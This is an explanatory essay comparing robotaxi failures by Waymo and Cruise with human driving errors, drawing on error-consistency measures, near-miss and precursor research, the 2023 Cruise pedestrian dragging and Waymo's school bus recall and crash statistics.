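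Robotaxis seem to make few slips, because their control software nearly always carries out the planned path. Most of their failures look like mistakes. The honking in Waymo's lot resembles one of Reason's medical examples, in which a doctor sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses meningitis. In both cases, a rule that nearly always works fails because of an overlooked exception. The Waymo that apparently drove on after losing sight of a police officer made an error closer to a lapse. These similarities are only in behavior, since a person who forgets and a program that deletes a record lose information for different reasons.

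*Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement* (Parker, Reason and colleagues, 1995) surveyed more than 1,600 drivers and supported an earlier division of bad driving into harmless lapses, dangerous errors and deliberate violations. It describes lapses as absent-minded behavior that mainly affects the driver responsible. A driver who takes the wrong exit, for example, arrives late. Harmless robotaxi failures mainly affect other people. When an empty robotaxi gets stuck in the street, it holds up everyone behind it, and there is no driver inside whose own delay would be a reason to fix the problem quickly.

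### Six failures compared

The table compares six robotaxi failures with human error by trigger, form and spread. "Alike" under trigger means the same thing would also trouble a competent driver. Under form, it means a driver might go wrong in the same way. Under spread, it means there is no sign of many cars failing together in a way that human drivers would not.

| Failure | Trigger | Form | Spread |
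|---|---|---|---|
| Cone on the hood | Unlike | Partly alike | Unlike |
| Driving into wet concrete | Partly alike | Alike | Alike, as far as anyone knows |
| Freezing near an emergency | Alike | Unlike | Partly alike |
| Honking in the parking lot | Partly alike | Unlike | Unlike |
| Circling | Unknown | Unlike | Alike, as far as anyone knows |
| Stopping in the blackout | Alike | Partly alike | Unlike |

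A cone on the hood would hardly trouble a human driver, who would take it off. A driver who couldn't get out would wait, somewhat like the robotaxi, but probably at the curb rather than in the middle of Steiner Street. The trick worked on car after car from two companies, which suggests that the weakness was in the design rather than in any one vehicle.

The concrete case is the most humanlike of the six. A car with a human driver would also sink into wet concrete and get stuck. The trigger is only partly humanlike, because workers with flags at both ends of the block would have warned off most attentive drivers. But drivers aren't always attentive. Reason describes a bus driver in Wales who, in 1982, took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker and hit a low railway bridge, killing six people. The driver told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving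 a double-decker bus."

Reason's general rule is that when the mind lacks something it needs, it falls back on what is frequent and familiar. The Cruise car may have done something similar if its software relied on a map showing Golden Gate Avenue as an ordinary street. But the cause is unknown, so this judgment rests on what the car did and could change if the logs became public.

Emergency scenes confuse human drivers as well as robotaxis, and both can get in the way of ambulances. But Understanding AI observes that human drivers don't tend to freeze with indecision for minutes at a time. It is harder to judge whether robotaxi errors spread between cars differently from human ones. Four or five Waymos stacked up near the Austin shooting, but a row of human drivers can also get stuck behind one stopped car.

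A human driver might well honk once at a car backing toward them, so the trigger for the honking in the parking lot was partly humanlike. The honking was unlike a human driver's in that it lasted up to an hour and came from a whole lot full of cars.

The cause of the circling in Scottsdale is unknown. Reason describes a somewhat similar human error, in which people may misjudge how far along they are after an interruption and needlessly repeat a step. One extra lap could pass for this kind of error, but eight are too many. No other Waymo is known to have circled that lot at the same time.

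Human drivers also hesitate at dark traffic lights, but they don't normally wait several minutes for someone elsewhere to confirm that it is safe to go, so the form of the error is only partly similar. The clearest difference is how widely the error spread, because hundreds of Waymos depended on the same small group of remote assistants.

In four of the six cases, the car's behavior becomes less humanlike the longer it lasts. A pause beside a fire engine, a honk, a second lap and a moment's hesitation at a dark signal are all ordinary. Reason counts monitoring, or occasional checks that things are going to plan, among the stages of any action. Robotaxis appear weakest at this stage. Their software checks many times a second for a collision ahead, but it seems much worse at checking whether the car has made progress in the last five minutes. This is an inference from the cars' behavior, and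 it suggests a fairly modest remedy. A car that detected sooner that it was getting nowhere would still make odd errors, but most would end before they attracted attention.

Robotaxis often get into trouble in the same situations as people, but then stay in it longer or in greater numbers. The claim by Schneier and Sanders therefore holds better for the form the errors take and how widely they spread than for what triggers them.

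### Objections to the claim

These errors may be less unlike human ones than they seem. People make most of them too, and far more people than robotaxis have driven into floods. Nobody has counted how often human drivers freeze at a fire or circle a parking lot, so judgments about which errors look human rest on a general sense of how people behave. That sense is probably right that a six-minute stop or eight laps would be unusual for a person, but it is less reliable for a one-minute stop, which a nervous driver might easily make.

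Human errors can be as bizarre as those in robotaxi videos. Reason retells a story from *The Spectator* of 1711 about Will Honeycombe, who picked up an odd pebble near the Thames to give to a friend and soon afterward took out his watch. He then threw the watch into the river and put the pebble in his pocket. Readers recognize this as a slip in which he swapped two objects, because they have made smaller slips themselves. Perhaps an error seems weird only when the onlooker doesn't know its mechanism. If so, robotaxi failures will look more ordinary as their causes become better known.

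This is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but the tests of trigger, form and spread don't depend on whether an error looks strange. Knowing why the Waymos honked may make the error seem less strange, but it doesn't make a parking attendant more likely to honk for an hour.

Some prediction failures also closely resemble human errors. According to Cruise's chief executive, the car that hit an articulated bus in 2023 relied on a prediction about the bus's hidden front section instead of the rear section directly ahead. In Cummings's somewhat different account, the software expected a bus of normal dimensions and rejected correct lidar data. In both versions, an expectation overrode good evidence. Reason writes that train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because they are used to a green one at that spot, and he links such errors to the Harrow rail disaster of 1952.

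A harder objection to answer is that several of these failures came from ordinary design decisions, not from strange perception. Engineers decided that a Waymo should honk at a car reversing toward it, sometimes ask for confirmation at a dark signal, and stop by default. These choices were sensible for the situations they had in mind. Cummings herself writes that automation replaces human errors in operation with human errors in coding. On this view, the honking was a human mistake, because someone had misapplied a good rule when programming the car months earlier.

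This is largely right for the honking and the blackout, because the causes Waymo stated support it. It probably also applies to the cone. The causes aren't public for the concrete, the circling and most of the emergency stoppages, so those cases don't support either side.

Whoever repairs the software needs to know that an engineer wrote a rule too broadly, but a paramedic behind a stopped car needs to know what the car will do next. Experience with human drivers is a poor guide to that, even if a human wrote the rule. The engineers who wrote the honking rule, for example, would presumably not have followed it themselves at four in the morning.

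Another problem is that people mostly film bizarre failures, so viral videos can't show what share of robotaxi errors are unlike human ones. The conclusion about circling relies on these videos more than most others do. But the evidence on emergencies comes largely from fire department memos, and the blackout figures come from Waymo. Those records contain many long freezes and shared failures, so the evidence for these doesn't depend on viral videos.

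Robotaxis might also be beginners. Hogan expects the cars to learn the social side of driving one situation at a time, as people did. But a person driving for the first time already has years of experience with police officers and with being in someone's way. That experience is why Hogan stayed behind the police in his first traffic break, while a Waymo tried to pass them.

### Measuring the difference

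Verdicts like those in the table depend on judgment, but vision researchers can measure part of the difference between human and machine errors. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) describes a measure called error consistency, which shows whether two observers fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Two drivers might each handle 95% of difficult scenes but fail on entirely different ones.

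Both observers have to judge the same cases. Their observed agreement, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, is the share of cases that both get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, the agreement expected by chance is

*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

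κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Kappa is 0 if the errors overlap only by chance and 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same cases. A negative value means the errors overlap less than they would by chance.

Suppose a driver and a robotaxi each handle 95% of the same 1,000 scenes and fail on the other 50. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. If they agree on 91% of the scenes, kappa is 0.005/0.095, or about 0.05. If they agree on 98%, kappa is 0.075/0.095, or about 0.79.

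| Observed agreement | Failures in common, out of 50 each | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0.905 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 40 | 0.79 |

The driver and the robotaxi agreed on 91% of scenes but had only five failures in common. Both are usually right, so they would agree on most scenes even if they had nothing else in common.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and 16 neural networks that recognize objects in pictures. In one experiment, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these pictures, kappa averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between ResNet-50, a widely used network, and people. Networks agreed much more closely with each other than with people, and kappa was 0.71 between ResNet-50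 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system.

Some later models make errors much more like people's. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also tried to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched people's errors as closely as people matched one another's. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. Greater accuracy evidently doesn't make a model's errors human, but the four models show that the gap can close. *LAION-C* (2025), a test that uses distorted images, also reports a wide range, with kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

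Whether a model errs like a person also depends on how the person is tested, because people's own errors change with how long they can look. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 153 people to 960 questions about images. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, the average agreement (kappa) between one person and the majority of the others was 0.37. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, it rose to 0.63. Models that process image and question together erred, on average, most like the people who took their time, while models that process the two separately erred more like people who had only glimpsed the image.

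No published test of this kind appears to compare robotaxis with human drivers, but one would be feasible. Researchers could take a thousand recorded scenes with coned lanes, unlit traffic signals, fire hoses and flooded dips, run a company's software on them in simulation, and put licensed drivers through the same scenes in a simulator. Independent judges would mark whether the software and the drivers handled each scene. The drivers would need the same view and the same few seconds as the car, because someone studying a video at leisure would do better than someone at the wheel.

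Such a test would mainly measure trigger. Two cars with the same software would probably have a kappa near 1, and comparing that with the kappa between two human drivers would give some idea of spread. The test would miss form, because the basic measure records only whether each attempt was right or wrong. A driver who runs over a hose and a robotaxi that freezes in front of it would count as agreeing. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a variant that compares the responses themselves, which might help. Judges could sort failures into kinds, such as stopping in the lane or driving through, and check whether both drivers failed in the same way.

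The measure also has weaknesses. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) finds that large differences in accuracy explain part of the low consistency between people and networks. For example, if a driver handles 99% of scenes and a robotaxi handles 90%, chance agreement is 0.892. Even if the robotaxi fails on every scene that defeats the driver, agreement can't exceed 0.91, so kappa can't exceed about 0.17. A low kappa might therefore reflect only the robotaxi's higher failure rate, not a difference in which scenes are hard for it. The same paper attributes the high consistency between networks to biases in the step that turns a network's internal data into an answer, so the finding that machines err alike is also less secure than it looked in 2020.

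Rare failures also make the estimate unstable. If a driver and a robotaxi are each 95% accurate on 100 scenes, each fails five times. Kappa is 0.16 if they share one failure and 0.37 if they share two. A useful test would need thousands of scenes, or a deliberately difficult selection in which both drivers and robotaxis fail often.

### Trust after easy errors

A robotaxi stuck behind a cone looks foolish because a person could solve the problem easily. Such errors seem especially damaging to trust. In two experiments from 2006, people searched for targets with an automated aid. In one, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the other, it erred either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and the researchers also varied whether its errors were misses or false alarms.

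Both times, people who had seen the aid fail at something easy trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. A likely reason is that a system's errors stand out more when people can easily do the task themselves, according to *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity in people watching automated systems err.

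A recent experiment did not find the same effect on what people were willing to pay. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

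The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Task difficulty made little difference. People who had seen the tool fail at easy tasks bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail at difficult ones bid 25, a gap that could well be chance (p = 0.16). Easy errors did have a larger effect on questionnaire answers about how useful participants expected AI to be (p = 0.036). So easy failures may have hurt the tool's reputation more than they affected bids.

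Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends partly on how clearly people understand what a tool can and can't do. People rely on a calculator, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know its limits. In the experiment, all the failures were at one end of the difficulty scale, so participants could learn the pattern quickly. But someone who sees a robotaxi circling a parking lot can't tell which other lots would cause the same problem, and the company usually doesn't say. The older finding may therefore be the better guide to how people react on the street, although neither experiment involved cars.

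Losing trust in a person after a basic error is often justified, because people who fail at easy tasks tend to fail at harder ones too. Someone who can't add probably can't do calculus, and a driver who sits motionless in the street for six minutes may be drunk or ill. Suppose one driver in 100 is dangerous, and dangerous drivers are 1,000 times as likely as others to stop like this. A driver who stops this way would then have about a 91% chance of being dangerous.

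Machine abilities don't follow the same order as human ones. Suppose one version of robotaxi software in 100 is dangerous, but dangerous versions freeze only twice as often as safe ones. Seeing a car freeze then raises the probability that its software is dangerous from 1% to about 2%. The figures are invented, but they show how an inference that would be reasonable about a person can be a bad one about a machine.

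In the 2006 experiments, the aid whose misses were all on easy trials missed nothing on the difficult ones. Yet people had begun to disagree with it on those difficult trials, where they needed its help.

Some evidence suggests that robotaxis can also be bad at easy things and good at important ones. In 2023, while San Francisco's firefighters were filing their memos, a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Understanding AI reports that Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than a typical human driver and paid no injury claims, when three or four would have been normal. The study counted only crashes for which Waymo was at least partly at fault, so it could miss crashes that an odd stop helped to cause. Still, this evidence suggests that Waymos were unlikely to run into things, even though some of them froze.

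Distrust makes more sense when it is limited to the kinds of situations where the cars have failed. Someone who has seen Waymos freeze at fires has good reason to doubt that they will behave well at the next one, especially if the company hasn't explained what went wrong. The passenger whose Waymo drove into a closed freeway lane drew a conclusion only about highways, which was about all the evidence supported. California's regulator later reached much the same conclusion and let the cars keep driving on city streets.

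## Do harmless failures warn of harmful ones?

When California ordered Waymo off its freeways in November 2026, the company pointed out that its cars had not hit or injured anyone in the closed lanes, but the regulator still treated the incidents as warnings. Some failures are harmless only by luck and deserve almost as much attention as an injury, while others are harmless for good reasons and are little help in predicting future crashes. Safety engineers have argued for almost a century about how to tell the two kinds apart.

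### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every workplace accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. He drew on work with about 1,500 organizations, according to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. The triangle suggests that a company can save lives by preventing the many small accidents at the bottom, because it should then also have fewer of the rare ones at the top.

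Yorio and Moore (2018) point out in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. A more serious objection is that small and large accidents often have different causes. Michael Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, said in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that he and his colleagues noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with the ones that sprained their ankles. Marriott finds few, if any, causal links between minor and major accidents, and argues that work on the minor ones distracts companies from the hazards that kill.

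Still, the triangle has some predictive value. Yorio and Moore studied more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and found that a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. More severe incidents were generally stronger predictors, although the exact pattern depended on how the researchers sorted injuries by severity.

This is good evidence that mines with many small accidents are more dangerous. It doesn't show that the small accidents and the deaths had the same causes, since careless management could produce more of both. Earlier studies that directly compared causes disagreed. The finding also concerns events that regulators considered serious enough to report, such as roof falls and fires. A car that stops for a traffic cone hasn't had an accident, even by Heinrich's definition, which required at least some property damage.

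### Events that share a cause

The criticism doesn't refute the narrower claim that a harmless event warns of a harmful one if both share a cause. Such a harmless event is a precursor. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, defines precursors more strictly as "events that must occur for an accident to happen". Entering a closed lane meets even this definition, because a car must enter the lane before it can hit a worker there.

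Precursors are useful because they happen more often than the accidents they warn of. If a failure happens *r* times per mile, and a fraction *q* of those failures also involve the conditions needed to hurt someone, injuries happen at a rate of *r* × *q* per mile. Suppose a car enters a closed lane once every 100,000 miles, and a worker is in its path one time in 200. It would then hit a worker once every 20 million miles. After five million miles, the company would still have a 78% chance of having hurt nobody, but it would already have seen about 50 harmless entries that revealed the problem.

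By the same arithmetic, fixing the wrong failure achieves little. If the company stopped its cars from honking in parking lots, neither *r* nor *q* would change for closed lanes.

People tend to draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. When the mission narrowly escaped failure, people rated the manager almost as highly as when it simply succeeded, even though the manager had made the same decisions as in a mission that failed. People who knew of earlier near misses also became more willing to take a risk. In later work, Dillon and Tinsley found that people become more careful when they think of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, but may become less careful when they think of it as a disaster that was avoided.

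Hindsight causes the opposite mistake, because after a disaster almost any earlier oddity can look like a warning. In *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, Corcoran (2004) jokes about the "great retrovisual acuity" with which people identify the precursors of famous accidents. A fair test must rely on what an engineer could have concluded beforehand. The worst injury in Cruise's history is a good test case because the company's cars had already been stopping in odd places for more than a year.

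### The dragging on October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco. The light turned green, and a woman started across the far crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

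The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the most detailed account, a report that Cruise filed with California regulators (Cruise, 2024). An appendix by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructs what the car did. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She enters the crosswalk while the Cruise car is moving at 5.5 mph |
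| 5.3 before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; the car has sped up to 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| 0.25 before | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | The car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
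| 5.8 after | The system detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the car could have avoided her entirely if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. The figures support both statements. But 0.78 seconds was the last moment at which a braking command would have worked, so the software would have had no time to interpret what its sensors detected. Koopman's criticism of what the car did in the earlier seconds is stronger. The car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, which left it less room to stop. It sped up because its software predicted that she would be gone in time, and the software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her.

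The dragging is easier to judge. Just before the impact, the lidar could detect only her raised leg, so the software misjudged where she was and recorded a collision with the side of the car. The car was programmed to stay put after a frontal collision but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

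Remote assistance could not prevent this because the car moved again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Cruise's staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if the woman's legs had not interfered with a wheel. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. The trigger would have been difficult for a person too, but the form of the error was unlike a human one.

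### Did the odd stops give warning?

Koopman writes that there were "ample warnings", meaning that when Cruise cars got in the way of emergency crews, they showed that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. He is probably right in this general sense, because the absence of a driver links the two kinds of failure. A person in the driver's seat could have moved a stalled car away from a fire and could also have kept the car still on October 2.

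But an engineer could have studied every stalled Cruise car in San Francisco without learning that the software might pull over with a person under the car. A car that loses contact with a server and stops in a crosswalk has a different fault from one that misjudges where it hit someone and then moves.

Other incidents more closely resembled the crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the defect could cause the car to move after it hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise cars had also driven onto fire hoses, which lie low on the ground. If the cars had trouble detecting low objects close to their wheels, the hose incidents were precursors, but Cruise never published their cause. NHTSA also identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, similar to how the Cruise car sped up toward the woman before the Nissan hit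 her.

The most useful precursors would have been minor collisions after which a Cruise car correctly pulled over, though nobody would have called these failures. According to the recall report, the cars responded to many collisions by pulling over. This is usually the better response, since a car left in traffic after a scraped fender is a hazard. The software's error about the side of the car, or the map's error about the lane, might have shown up in such a collision without causing harm.

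*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately because the public had criticized them for blocking traffic. If so, an attempt to fix a harmless failure helped cause the dragging. This is conjecture, and the published parts of the investigation don't give this reason. The recall also counts slightly against it, because it covers software dating back to October 2021, before the best-known Cruise jams, though Cruise could have changed the rule later.

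Cruise's response fits what Dillon and Tinsley found, even though this time somebody had been badly hurt. Its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The Autopian, quoting the investigation, reports that Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, and another senior executive decided that a shutdown wasn't justified, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

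Three weeks later, Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. A small fleet would rarely have such a collision. But Waymo now drives about 33 million miles a quarter in California alone, and at that mileage a fault this rare would cause between three collisions a quarter and one every nine months.

Cruise also never mentioned the dragging to the press and left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's permits on October 24, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November.

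### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Schools in Austin counted 19 violations by Waymos and schools in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

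Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). The stated defect was that a car could slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). So the software had at least partly responded to the bus before the car passed it.

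The Waymo that drove into a flood in San Antonio also slowed down first, and another apparently drove on after losing sight of a police officer who had told it to wait. These two failures and the school bus cases might all come from one weakness in how the software decides that it has waited or slowed down enough. If so, each is a precursor of the others. Nobody has shown this, however, and in at least one school bus case the car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

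Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record, but that is weak evidence that the behavior was safe. If one such pass in 50 injured a child, 25 passes would still injure nobody about 60% of the time. A company's cars can therefore repeat a dangerous error for quite a while without injuring anyone.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced the earlier investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall has worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The agency has not published the total, and it has not yet concluded that the fix was inadequate.

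The update did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. For example, if the cars committed 12 violations in the 12 weeks of school before the update and 18 in the 24 weeks after it, most of the violations would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by a quarter. NHTSA could settle this by publishing the violations alongside the number of school buses the cars met.

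Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. Later changes may have worked, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car is cited only if a police officer or a camera catches it.

Many human drivers also pass stopped school buses, often because they are impatient or looking at something else. But some Waymo cars still passed buses after the company had identified the problem and changed the software in every affected car. A child stepping out from behind the bus would also be an ordinary event, since the bus stops to let children on and off. These violations are therefore among the clearest precursors of harm in Waymo's record.

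### Waymo's crash record

According to Waymo's latest figures, its cars were nevertheless in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June 2026, and include crashes regardless of fault.

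The comparison group matters because drivers crash more often in dense cities than on empty rural roads. In its previous update, Waymo (2026) described the benchmark as human drivers in the same areas over the same period. The method explained on its safety hub uses human crash rates on surface streets, so the record is weaker evidence about freeways, where the cars drove into construction zones.

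Waymo's own numbers are enough to estimate the uncertainty. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo had about 185. Chance alone could easily move a count of 185 up or down by about 27, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction. The true interval is wider because the human benchmark is also an estimate. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

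The figure for serious crashes is based on far fewer events. Suppose human drivers would have had 60 and Waymo had three, also a 95% reduction. The interval would then run from about 85% to 99%, and even the low end would be a large improvement. Deaths are rarer still. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles at that rate would produce only about three, too few for a precise comparison.

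In an earlier and more detailed study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo found that crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 92% and injury crashes at intersections by 96%. The intersection figure suggests that the cars are good at avoiding one of the most dangerous kinds of crash, even if a dark traffic light can leave them stuck.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but some of its research has gone through peer review, and Swiss Re worked on part of it. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). This limits the conclusion to the kinds of places where Waymo operates, though the benchmark partly addresses the objection by using drivers in the same cities.

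For this subject, the more important limitation is that the figures count only crashes, so they leave out any harm from a delayed ambulance.

A good average also doesn't show that a particular failure is safe. If the cars' handling of school buses had injured one child during those 270 million miles, the number of injury crashes would have risen from about 185 to 186, and the reduction would still round to 82%. Vogt's appeal to Cruise's overall record had the same weakness. An overall record helps a city decide whether to allow robotaxis, but it doesn't help engineers much in deciding whether a known fault needs fixing immediately.

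### How a fleet can freeze often and injure few

How often a robotaxi fleet gets stuck is a poor guide to how many injuries to expect from it. At the injury rate above, Waymo's California cars would have had about 23 injury crashes in the third quarter of 2026, or one for every 7,000 of their remote assistance stops. Heinrich had one injury for every ten accidents without one, and at that ratio we would expect far more injuries from a fleet that gets stuck so often. The comparison is loose, because a stop isn't an accident.

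Most of these stops happen because the software avoids a small chance of a crash by accepting a large chance of a delay. Suppose it detects something in the road that could be a person or a bag. Let *p* be the probability that it is a person, *H* the harm of hitting one, and *D* the harm of a needless stop. Driving on costs *pH* on average, and stopping costs about *D*, so the car should stop whenever

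*p* > *D*/*H*.

If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of hitting someone is above one in 10,000. In a million scenes where that probability is one in 1,000, a fleet that always stops would avoid hitting 1,000 people and make 999,000 needless stops. Almost all of its stops would look foolish on video, but each would be the right decision given what the software had detected.

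If an ambulance is waiting behind the car, a needless stop might be 2,000 times as harmful as usual. The chance of a real hazard needed to justify stopping then rises from one in 10,000 to one in five, so a car that was right to stop for something that was probably a bag would now usually be right to creep past it. Software that treats every needless stop as equally minor will make its worst mistakes in front of emergency vehicles. Waymo hasn't made public how its software weighs the harm of stopping.

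Stopping can also cause crashes, because the driver behind may hit a car that brakes unexpectedly. NHTSA investigated Cruise's cars for this kind of braking and closed the inquiry after Cruise had updated the software and shown that hard braking had become less common.

This trade-off explains why some cars freeze, but not why others pass school buses or enter closed lanes. Those cars kept going when they should have stopped, so their failures added no safety. Koopman's main recommendation after the dragging follows the same reasoning. He thinks a car that has hit something should wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves, even if it blocks the road.

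### A rule for sorting failures

An analyst can judge whether a harmless failure warns of an injury by imagining the same behavior in a scene where someone would get hurt. The car might be going faster, a person might be in the way, or an ambulance might be behind it. A failure deserves urgent attention if a small and common change would make it dangerous.

The Waymo car that drove into flood water in San Antonio and was carried into Salado Creek was empty. In California, slightly more than half of Waymo's miles have a rider aboard, so if San Antonio was similar, there was about an even chance that someone would have been inside. The car could have made the same mistake with a passenger, so the lack of injuries is very weak evidence of how dangerous the behavior was.

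A car with a cone on its hood isn't moving, so it wouldn't hit a person standing in front of it. Nor could the same failure happen at high speed, because people can place a cone only on a car that has stopped or nearly stopped. The stop could be dangerous if an ambulance were behind the car. Waymo's cars meet an active emergency vehicle about once every 51 miles. If they average 12 miles an hour, that is about once every four hours, so a ten-minute stop would coincide with such an encounter about 4% of the time. In most of those cases, the emergency vehicle could drive around the car. The cone failure is therefore a weak warning of injury on a wide street and a stronger one on a narrow street near a hospital.

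The circling car in Scottsdale is the least worrying of the three. If a child had run across the parking lot, the car would probably have braked, because a fault in choosing a route doesn't stop the software from detecting people. For the circling to hurt someone, something else would have to fail at the same time. The more likely danger was that the passenger, Mike Johns, would climb into the driver's seat, as he had considered, or that a passenger who urgently needed a doctor would be unable to get out.

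The rule gives these results for some other behaviors:

| Behavior | Change that could injure someone | How common the change is | Strength of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | A child crosses | Common, since children are getting on or off | Strong |
| Driving down a closed freeway lane | A worker is standing in it | Common while crews are working | Strong |
| Waiting at a dark traffic light | An ambulance can't get past | Fairly common in a large blackout | Moderate |
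| Honking at other robotaxis in a lot | No obvious change | Not applicable | Weak |
| Pulling over after a collision | A person is under the car | Rare, but the injury would be severe | Strong |

The car in San Francisco dragged the woman while pulling over after a collision. Until then, pulling over after a collision had been correct behavior, which is a reason to apply the rule to what the cars do correctly as well as to their mistakes. An engineer who asked what could make pulling over dangerous would probably have thought of a person under the car fairly quickly, without foreseeing the Nissan.

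But the rule depends on people taking such scenes seriously. According to Koopman, Cruise's staff called the sequence of events on October 2 an "insane hypothetical" even after it had happened. Simulation can make the exercise depend less on what people consider realistic. A company can take the recording of a harmless failure, add a pedestrian, a passenger or an ambulance, and run the software again. Cruise did something similar after the dragging. Over about three weeks, it searched its old driving data and simulated comparable collisions to find out how often the fault might recur.
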